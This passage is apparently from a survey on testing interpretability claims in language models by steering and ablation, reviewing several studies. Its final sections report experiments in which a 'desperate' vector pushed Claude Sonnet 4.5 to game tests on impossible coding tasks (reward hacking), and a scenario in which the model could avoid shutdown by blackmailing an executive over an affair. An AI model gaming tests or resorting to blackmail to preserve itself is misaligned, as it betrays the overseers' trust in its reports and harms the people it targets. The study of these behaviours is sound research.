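In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that every interpretability claim should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions that would define that quantity, and the alternatives that the evidence does not rule out. "Medical topic causes hedging" leaves out all three. A complete version might describe the average change in a layer-12 hedging score, across a stated set of non-medical prompts, when a researcher adds a particular medical vector at layer 8. It would also include the possibilities that a risk component in the vector may produce the whole effect and that hedging may have other causes that the experiment did not test.

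Causal Concept Graphs makes a claim about how one concept influences another in GPT-2, but its formula multiplies a regression weight by a recorded strength. Hidden common causes, reversed arrows or differences in scale could also explain the resulting value.

The number of alternatives a researcher must exclude depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, latents that mix concepts are good enough for classifying prompts, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing. Steering may only require separating a group of related concepts from the rest, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating individual concepts. Inferring a causal graph of single concepts is at least as demanding, because the researcher must also determine the directions of the arrows.

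The pragmatic school that Joshi and colleagues describe would instead judge such a graph by its results on a task where progress also serves the final goal, rather than by internal measures such as reconstruction error, which can look good even when a method has found nothing meaningful. On this view, a graph with many false arrows could still be useful if it helped an auditor find a behaviour's controlling latents faster than a simple ranking would.

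Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail in actual use. They think SAE-based probes failed on new kinds of text because the training data had not determined which latents would still work there. Their objection is sound when conditions change, but the guarantees they recommend depend on the assumption that a model represents its concepts linearly, which nobody can fully verify. They also accept that extensive testing partly addresses the concern about reliability. For a monitor that will see only prompts like those in its tests, testing may take less work than seeking such guarantees and be more convincing.

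Both positions call for intervening on the model after fitting a graph to its recorded activations. A pragmatist would test whether ablating the latents selected using the graph changes GPT-2's answers more than ablating the most active ones. Someone concerned with identifiability would test whether changing one variable changes the next as the arrow between them predicts.

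## Intervening on one concept and measuring another

Researchers can test whether "medical topic" affects "hedged wording" by changing the medical component of an activation and measuring hedging later in the computation. The main difficulty is that the vector for one concept usually overlaps with the detectors for others, so steering with it can change another concept's score before the model does any further computation.

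### The procedure

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a site, meaning the layer and the tokens whose activations will change.
2. Set concept A there by steering, by ablation, or by swapping in activations from a matched prompt.
3. Read concept B at a later layer and in the model's output, and compare both with an unchanged run on the same prompt.
4. Repeat with the roles of A and B reversed.
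5. Do this for every pair, and fill a matrix with one row per changed concept and one column per measured concept. Set it beside the correlation matrix from the same prompts.

The intervention has to be at a site where it changes A, since a failed intervention on A gives no information about whether A influences B. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this for 67 behaviours of a chat model, such as thoroughness and refusal. In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, they steered at layer 16 and read the activations at layer 20. Only 52 of the 67 steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Ong and colleagues then steered with only those 52, but still measured the other 15 behaviours.

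Steering adds $\alpha u$ to the activation, where $u$ is a concept vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the dose. For a swap, one needs two prompts that differ only in A, such as "Can I take ibuprofen on the plane?" and "Can I take a guitar on the plane?" One records the activation $h_m$ from the medical prompt and inserts it at the same place in the run on the guitar prompt. This transfers everything in which the two activations differ. To transfer only the medical component, one can use

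$$h' = h + (u^\top h_m - u^\top h)\,u$$

A swap sets the medical score to a value the model produces for a real, similar prompt, whereas in steering the researcher chooses how much to change the score. Swapping at a single token can leave the output unchanged even if the concept matters, because later attention layers can copy the original information back from other tokens.

### Overlap that looks like an effect

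Suppose the medical vector $u$ and the hedging detector $v$ both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. Adding 4 units along $u$ changes the hedging score to

$$v^\top(h + 4u) = v^\top h + 4 \times 0.3 = v^\top h + 1.2$$

The score has risen by 1.2 although no layer has run yet. The residual stream carries this increase on to layer 12 unless some layer cancels it. For a linear detector, the change at the later layer splits exactly into two parts:

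$$\Delta s_B = \alpha\, v^\top u + v^\top \sum_k (g'_k - g_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream in the ordinary run, and $g'_k$ is what it adds in the steered run. The term $\alpha\,v^\top u$ is the carry-over. The sum covers the layers between the two sites, and only the sum is evidence that the model computes hedging from the medical topic. Ablation also produces carry-over. If the ibuprofen prompt has a medical score of 4.1, removing the medical component lowers the hedging score by about 1.2 before any later layer acts.

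An invented example shows how much this can change the conclusion. A researcher steers at layer 8 by 4 units, reads at layer 12, and uses the same two vectors for steering and reading:

| Steered | Measured | Total change | Carry-over | Change from computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical topic | Hedged wording | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hedged wording | Medical topic | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The total changes suggest that each concept influences the other. After subtracting the carry-over, only the effect of medical topic on hedging remains. If the layer 12 detectors use different vectors from those used for steering, the carry-over has to be calculated from the steering and detector vectors actually used, and it may differ between the two rows.

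An SAE latent's score is not a projection, so one can instead add $\alpha u$ to the layer-12 activation from the ordinary run and apply the detector to the result. The change in score is the carry-over. One can also steer at one token and read at a later one. Each token has its own residual stream, so the added vector isn't present at the later token, and any change there must have come through attention.

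Subtracting the carry-over does not show what caused a change in the output. Layers after layer 12 receive the extra hedging component wherever it came from, and they may produce hedged words because of it. Steering with $u - 0.3v$, the part of the medical vector at right angles to the hedging detector, can test this. If the output no longer becomes more hedged, the overlap probably produced the effect. But this test can remove too much, because the model's own directions for the two concepts may overlap.

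### Controls for direction, dose and range

A random direction with the same length and the same cosine to $v$ has the same carry-over as the medical vector. For a cosine of 0.3, it is

$$r = 0.3\,v + 0.954\,w$$

where $w$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$. If the medical vector raises hedging more than each of 99 such directions does, the p-value is 0.01. An ordinary random direction matches only the length. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, its cosine with $v$ is typically about 0.02, so a dose of 4 has a carry-over of only 0.08.

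Random directions are necessary as controls because a model may react to any disturbance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how Gemma3-27B sometimes reports that someone has added a vector to its activations. It found units shortly after the steered layer that respond to vectors added in many different directions and suppress later units responsible for the model's default answer of "No".

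Steering a model in a random direction has a negligible effect in some experiments and a noticeable one in others. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards answering that they did not know. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions that disturbed unrelated text to the same degree raised it by 1 to 9 points.

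A further control is to steer with vectors for unrelated concepts. According to Ong and colleagues, the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour measured, since some behaviours change whichever concept one steers. Evidence that medical topic affects hedging is therefore stronger if steering medical topic changes hedging more than steering other concepts does on average.

Experiments should test several doses, including small ones. Carry-over into a linear detector is exactly proportional to the dose, so a curved response shows that later layers reacted. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probability of the steered concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most other concepts returns to its original value when the dose is large enough. Testing only a large dose could therefore miss a real side effect that appears at a moderate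 one.

The activations should also stay in their normal range. In the toy table of six prompts, medical scores ran from 0.1 to 4.1. Adding 4 to the question about the African river gives 4.2, just above the highest ordinary score. Adding 4 to the ibuprofen question gives 8.1, and the later layers may never have received such a value in training. Researchers can check this by comparing the steered score and the length of the whole activation with their distributions on ordinary prompts. This check can miss unusual combinations of normal scores, such as a high medical score on a question about a river.

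The right size for the added vector differs between models. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) set it as a multiple of the average length of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that scaling by length was not enough. At the layers they used, activations had a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector 10% as long as the activations worked for LLaMA but disturbed Gemma's predictions about 100 times too much, so they used 1% for Gemma.

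They then compared directions at an equal side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. This prevents a direction from looking better only because it disturbs the model more, but two directions may still disturb other kinds of text unequally.

### A matrix of effects for 67 behaviours

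Ong and colleagues applied most of this procedure to Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 67 behaviours, they built a vector from the mean difference between prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it. They steered with each vector on 96 prompts at five doses and sampled four replies each time. Gemma-4-31B then scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ against the dose of behaviour $i$. The entry in the matrix is the average slope over the $P$ prompts:

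$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

They tested each entry against the variation between prompts and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs had a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of doses.

Many effects were asymmetric. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. A correlation or cosine has only one value per pair, so it cannot predict both signs. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the best of five variants explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal vector was no evidence that steering would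 leave refusals unchanged.

A single pattern, with elaborate replies at one end and terse ones at the other, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only 9% to 10%, so steering does not simply reproduce the correlations in ordinary replies. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, though, because each entry of the matrix averages over 1,920 replies, while scores of single replies are noisier.

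This pattern makes some effects less specific than they look. A medical vector might increase hedging only because it makes replies more elaborate. When Ong and colleagues removed the pattern, about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same, so computing the matrix both with and without the pattern is worthwhile.

They also tested how well effects can be predicted from recordings of the unsteered model. A regression on ordinary text gave a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation at the later layer from the one at the earlier layer. With $v_i$ as the steering vector and $r_j$ as a probe for the other behaviour, the forecast is

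$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

Leaving out $W$ gives $v_i^\top r_j$, the carry-over per unit of dose. For behaviours whose effects the method had not used, the carry-over alone had an average rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.34 with the measured effects, and the full forecast reached 0.35 to 0.39. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. So recorded activations contain some information about the effects of steering, but far too little to replace the experiment.

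The same study shows why B should be measured in the output as well as at a later layer. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and used probes to measure the resulting change at the later layer, the measurements had a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.45 with the changes in the replies. They attribute most of the remaining error to imperfect probes. The reply scores are also imperfect. A second model agreed closely with the model that produced them, but blind human ratings reproduced their ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours that people checked.

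### Four concepts with known labels

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in natural text, so it is hard to tell whether an unexpected effect comes from the model or from a badly chosen detector. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating sentences from a grammar that set the values of four concepts in each one: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science.

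The experiment used generated sentences, about 382,000 to train detectors and 1,007 to test them. Repeating some training sentences more often than others set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain to chosen values from 0 to 1. This correlation existed only in the detectors' training data. The two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were unchanged, so the experiment tests how correlated data affect detectors, not how they affect what a language model learns.

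#### Recovering the concepts

Mueller and colleagues compared probes with several kinds of SAE and with the sparse shift autoencoders from the previous section. A ReLU SAE uses the ordinary sparsity penalty, a Top-K SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, and SpADE allows concepts to have more irregular shapes in activation space.

For each concept value $z_j$, such as "past tense", they found the latent $\hat f_j$ with the highest correlation on the training data. They then averaged the correlations over the concepts, on test sentences in which the concepts were independent:

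$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho(\hat f_j, z_j)$$

This mean correlation coefficient is 1 if every concept has a latent that follows it perfectly. Probes scored highest by a wide margin when the training correlation was below about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K SAEs generally scored best among the methods without labels. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large natural-text datasets did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences. Scores stayed steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 for probes and SpADE, and up to 1 for sparse shift autoencoders. The results were similar when the correlated concepts were past tense and passive voice, except that the SAEs trained on natural text were much better at recovering past tense.

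Further tests traced the shortfall in the SAE scores to each concept being spread over many latents. A probe usually needed about ten latents before its performance levelled off, and with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. However, most latents were informative about only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept almost perfectly from all the latents together.

#### Steering the recovered latents

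Mueller and colleagues expected that if each latent is informative about only one concept, steering it would change only that concept. They thought any failures would come from steering too small a part of the intended concept.

To test it, they took the latent that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects. A probe on the model's final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. With $S_{ij}$ as the change in value $j$ when they steered the latent for value $i$, the two scores are

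$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|} \qquad\qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}$$

Both sums run over the values of the other three concepts. Independence is high if a concept responds to its own latent much more than to the others. Selectivity is high if a latent changes its own concept much more than the others. The intended effect is not part of the sum below the line, so both scores can exceed 1. These are the means, with the highest single value in brackets:

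| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
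| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed several others. The selectivity scores depend on the number of other values, which is seven to nine here. If a latent changed its own value and eight others equally, its selectivity would be 1/8, or 0.125. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average unintended change is 43% as large as the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.84 means that it is 15% as large.

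Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make steering less selective. Mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. Correlated training data are therefore not the main reason for the side effects in this experiment.

#### Effects that add up but are not selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once, at doses from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. They call two latents disjoint if the joint effect on a concept is the sum of the separate effects:

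$$\Delta_i(\hat f_i, \hat f_j) = \Delta_i(\hat f_i) + \Delta_i(\hat f_j)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of concept value $i$. The predicted sums matched the measured changes almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in both models.

Two latents can be disjoint but poorly selective, because disjointness depends on whether their effects interact, not on how many concepts each latent changes. Suppose steering "medical topic" raises the medical score by 2.0 and the hedging score by 0.8, while steering "hedged wording" raises the medical score by 0.5 and the hedging score by 1.5. If steering both raises the medical score by 2.5 and the hedging score by 2.3, the latents are disjoint because their effects add exactly, but each latent still changes both concepts.

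Effects can add in this way even if the later layers do nothing in response to the added vectors. Both vectors then pass along the residual stream to the final probe, and their effects add exactly because the probe's log-odds are weighted sums of the activation's entries. The sparse shift autoencoders are the clearest case, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the probe is also applied. No layer lies between the steering and the probe, so an $R^2$ of 1.00 follows from arithmetic. The side effects of these latents must come from overlap with the probe's weights, and are not evidence that the model computes one concept from another.

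The other SAEs act on a middle layer, so the later layers could contribute to the change in the probe's score. The total change doesn't separate their contribution from the carry-over. The probe's good results on ordinary sentences don't rule out carry-over, because two vectors can overlap even when their scores don't correlate on ordinary text.

Additive effects are still useful to an engineer. In the example above, adding −0.53 doses of hedging to one dose of medical topic would raise the medical score by 1.73 and leave the hedging score unchanged. This works only if the effects are also proportional to the dose, including for negative doses, and the test of disjointness does not show that they are.

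The choice of latents could explain these results, since the latents that correlate best with a concept may not be the ones the model uses to produce it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the final probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

The experiment does not show that steering is never selective. It used sentences from an artificial grammar and only four concepts, all with distinct categories. The main outcome was a probe's reading rather than the models' text, although a few sample texts did change in the expected way. The selectivity test used a dose five times the latent's highest recorded activation, and smaller doses might give different results where later layers respond. But even with correct labels for every sentence, good recovery scores didn't predict selective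 steering, so high recovery in natural text, where labels are less reliable, is no better assurance of selectivity.

### Directions for reading and directions for changing

The best detector for a concept may be a poor tool for changing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found this when they sorted latents by two scores. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly raised the latent's activation while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the top token on the list became.

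Among 100 latents scored from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering it at moderate doses did not bring the concept into the text, and at a high dose the model repeated the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about hair.

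Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often steered texts contained the listed tokens. That test is partly circular, because the output score uses the same list. AxBench is a fairer test, which scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, is fluent and follows instructions. Choosing latents by output score raised the AxBench score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a twofold to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with lower figures that AxBench's developers had reported for SAEs, not with their own results without selection.

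Testing a correlation between latents can therefore give a false negative. The "medical topic" latent with the best detection score may have little influence on later layers, even though the model uses its medical information through other latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, in several tasks, the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best ones for steering. Other latents with directions similar to a probe's steered comparably well, so including them can help. Concept vectors have the same problem. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a layer but not aligned with the output, for which adding the mean difference has no effect.

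#### Why the best probe subtracts noise

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Among texts with the same label, each entry has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The mean difference is $(1, 0)$. A probe with direction $(1, -0.9)$ separates the texts better, because subtracting 0.9 times the second entry removes much of the shared noise from the first. If the scores are normally distributed, this probe ranks a text with the concept above one without it 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the mean difference.

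The second entry is no use for steering. Adding a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction raises the first entry by only 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. If later layers read the concept from the first entry, the probe steers less effectively than the mean difference and also disturbs something unrelated.

Sadeghi and Becker studied this difference with a family of directions that runs from one extreme to the other:

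$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations among texts with the same label. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for this covariance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, they tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured every steering effect at the same size of side effect on neutral text.

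In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes ranked 96% to 98% of text pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In a check at ten depths, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 cases.

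The best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe was given longer extracts from the reviews than the steering prompts contained. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. They measured changes in the relative probabilities of answers or words, so a larger effect does not necessarily change what a model writes. They also tested only one family of directions and did not test SAE latents.

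These results favour choosing the two directions separately, with a probe to read hedging and a mean difference to change the medical topic. But a mean difference that steers strongly can still mix several concepts. Sadeghi and Becker use neutral sentences to measure side effects, which wouldn't reveal a specific effect on hedging. Hiramatsu and colleagues found such a mixture of concepts in a vector they built from unsafe and safe replies. They matched each activation in the unsafe group to its nearest neighbour in the safe group, subtracted the safe activation from the unsafe one, and trained a small SAE on the differences. Some of the SAE's directions were related to rejecting requests, and removing these from the original vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

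## Studies that tested observed associations by intervention

Several research groups have observed an association inside a language model and then tested it by changing the model's computation. Most of these interventions had an effect, but the association did not always predict which ones would work. Some experiments also tested a different link from the one observed.

### Groups of correlated latents in Gemma 2 2B

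In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues looked for the latents corresponding to each of the two parts of a question, such as the country and the requested fact in "What is the capital city of China?" They used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer. Their questions covered three facts about each of ten countries, translations of eleven words into three languages, and five transformations (such as the past tense) of eight verbs. Without intervention, the model answered all of them correctly.

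For each question, they wrote a prompt with three solved examples before the question itself. They then built groups of latents in four steps:

1. In each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link a latent to one in the next layer if their activations over the prompt's tokens have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text.
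4. Treat each connected set of the remaining latents as a group.

The researchers ablated each group and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. For most questions, only two or three groups had a large effect. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the completion of the prompt about China's capital. Without the China group, the most likely completion was "Madrid" at 39%, followed by four other European capitals.

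#### Why a correlation of 0.9 is easy to reach

The prompt about China's capital has about 32 tokens, one of which is "China". Two latents that are active only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one detects Asian countries and the other detects words that start with C. If the second latent is also active on another token, at 40% of its strength on "China", the correlation is still 0.93.

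Chance matches are also common. If two latents are each active on one random token out of 32, they have a 1 in 32 chance of being active on the same token. With 50 such latents in each of two neighbouring layers, about 78 of the 2,500 pairs would pass the threshold by chance. Removing the frequent latents makes this problem worse, because the rare ones that remain tend to be active on very few tokens of a short prompt.

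Repeated words provide a stricter test. "Capital" occurs four times in the prompt, and if two latents were each active on four random tokens, they would be active on the same four in only about one of every 36,000 pairs.

Latents in neighbouring layers may also be linked because they represent the same concept, which is a simpler explanation than one concept influencing another. Much of the residual stream stays the same from one layer to the next, so the SAEs for both layers may each have a latent for that concept.

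#### How the researchers chose the groups

Deng and colleagues used the correlations to find candidate groups of latents, then chose among them by hand. They first read the latents' published descriptions, but these were unreliable. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For the country questions, they kept the groups whose ablation changed the answers in the most interpretable way. No single group worked well for words or verbs, so they merged several groups with large effects. For verbs, they also selected groups separately for each verb and transformation, because this gave the best steering results.

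The success rates below therefore come from groups that the researchers had already selected for their effects. Most groups of correlated latents had hardly any effect, so these rates are a poor guide to a typical group.

#### Steering towards a different answer

The steering tests used new prompts without solved examples. Deng and colleagues set the group for the prompt's own country or fact to zero and raised another group by a fraction of its highest recorded activation. A trial succeeded if the model gave the answer that matched the raised group. For example, when they asked for China's main language but raised the Nigeria group, the model answered "English" with 71% probability.

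| What the intervention changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country, word or verb | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The fact, language or transformation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

A general disturbance of the model can't explain these results, because it would not make the model name the right currency for a country that the prompt doesn't mention. In a few trials, the original and expected answers were the same, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the expected language for Nigeria, the UK and the USA is English. If every country is paired with every other, this affects 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%.

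The choice of dose matters more. Deng and colleagues used the dose with the highest success rate on the same trials, so someone who had to fix the dose in advance could easily get much lower rates. When they changed the country, a dose of 10% of the highest activation gave 96% success, 20% gave 54%, and 25% gave 22%. When they changed the word to translate, success fell from 75% at a dose of 5% to 18% at a dose of 15%.

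The verb results vary widely by transformation. Steering towards the first letter of a verb worked 81% of the time, while steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Choosing a separate steering strength for the past tense raised its success rate to 3%. One failure suggests that a group was mislabelled. When Deng and colleagues amplified the group labelled "sink" in past-tense prompts about "break" and "hide", the model wrote "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the group may represent words that begin with "s".

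#### Groups compared with single latents

For country facts, Deng and colleagues also steered with only the latent whose ablation had the largest effect. This succeeded in 83% of trials for changing the country, 83% for changing the fact and 75% for changing both. Steering with the groups of latents succeeded more often, in 96%, 93% and 90% of trials respectively, but one latent produced most of the effect.

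This comparison changes both the number of latents and how they are chosen. To find out whether the correlations helped, one could compare each group with the same number of latents chosen for their individual effects, whether or not they correlate.

Ablating the verb groups also impaired other tasks more than ablating the country groups did. Ablating the country groups left accuracy on the verb questions at 100% and on translation at 93%. Ablating the verb groups reduced accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%.

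Unlike Causal Concept Graphs, these experiments changed the model's own computation, but they did not test the links between latents in a group. They changed all the latents in a group together, often across many layers, so a latent in a late layer could have raised the answer's probability directly rather than through the earlier ones. A link could be tested by ablating only the earlier latent and measuring the later one. The results show that raising a hand-picked group of latents by a well-chosen amount is often enough to make Gemma answer about a different country.

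### Emotion vectors and preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues measured both an association and a steering effect for the same vectors, so their study shows how well the association predicts the steering effect. They used the 171 emotion vectors described in the first section.

Researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, such as "format data into tables and spreadsheets", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They recorded each choice by comparing the logits of the answers "A" and "B", then used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. The scores ranged from 521 for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack to 2,885 for openly admitting uncertainty.

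In separate prompts, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores on the tokens that named the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

The type of activity is a possible confounder. Sixteen activities are unsafe or "misaligned", such as deceiving the model's creators, and most have low Elo scores and high "hostile" scores. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without these sixteen gives about 0.49 for "blissful" and −0.50 for "hostile". Part of this weakening comes from the narrower range of Elo scores, so harmful activities explain some, but not all, of the association.

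#### Steering the preferences

For the intervention, Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two halves. In the model's middle layers, they added an emotion vector to the tokens naming the activities in one half and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a given rival would win 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. The opposite signs are a useful control, because a general disturbance of the same strength should shift both scores in the same direction.

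They repeated this with 35 vectors. The correlation between a vector's original association with preference and its steering effect was 0.85. The forecasts of Ong and colleagues, described in the previous section, matched measured side effects much less closely, with rank correlations of at most 0.39.

The prediction in the emotion study was easier than the one in Ong and colleagues' study. It involved one outcome instead of 67, and the 35 vectors were chosen to include both positive and negative associations. Choosing such a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

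The 35 vectors may also share one component. A vector's association with preference correlated with how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76). If the model's choices depend on one direction that separates good from bad, each emotion vector will contain some amount of it, and that amount will determine both the vector's association with preference and its effect on the choices. The experiment would then be good evidence that pleasantness affects the choices, but weak evidence that "blissful" has an effect of its own.

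The steering was also large compared with the differences between activities. The published "blissful" scores for the 64 activities run from −0.019 to 0.038. They appear to be cosine similarities, which the study uses elsewhere, so they express the emotion component as a fraction of the activation's length. The steering added a vector half as long as an average activation, or about nine times the full range of scores.

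Steering at 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, can change how the model interprets an activity. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while steering with "blissful" at 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Some of the 212-point increase may therefore come from the model misreading the option.

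#### Layers where the association has no effect

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated both measurements at different layers for "blissful" and "hostile". The correlation with preference was about the same in all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. They suggest that attention in the middle layers may use the emotion component on the activity's tokens to select the preferred option. If so, the emotion could still be read from those tokens in later layers, but the answer would no longer depend on it there. A researcher who studied only a late layer would find a strong correlation but almost no steering effect.

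#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking here means passing a programming task's tests without solving the task. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that the "desperate" score in one transcript rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once the model had passed the tests with a trick. A single transcript is weak evidence of an association, but they then ran a larger experiment on seven programming tasks that have no honest solution.

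The researchers varied the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1, at most a fifth of the strength in the preference test. With the "desperate" vector, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% at the lowest strength to about 70% at the highest. With the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to about 10%. In one task, which required adding up a list impossibly fast, the model cheated in 30% of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%.

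The effect was not always visible in the text. In the example given for the "desperate" vector, the model cheated without any sign of emotion. With the "calm" vector subtracted, it wrote in capitals and openly considered whether it was supposed to cheat.

The name "desperate" may be too specific for what the vector does. When the model completed the sentence "I feel", the vector also raised the probabilities of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous". Mueller and colleagues found the same lack of selectivity in their experiment with artificial sentences. The vector might therefore increase cheating through a component that several of these emotions share.

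Pleasantness alone does not explain the study's other results. In another test, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive who was having an affair. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering towards "angry" made it more common up to a strength of about 0.025 and less common at higher strengths, apparently because the stronger anger disrupted the model's planning. At a strength of 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

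The reward-hacking experiment shows that adding the "desperate" vector makes cheating more likely in these seven tasks, but not how much the model's ordinary "desperate" activation contributes to cheating. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector reduced cheating, but a closer test of that contribution would return the "desperate" score to its level before the first failed attempt and leave everything else unchanged.

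### Emotion vectors in models that read images

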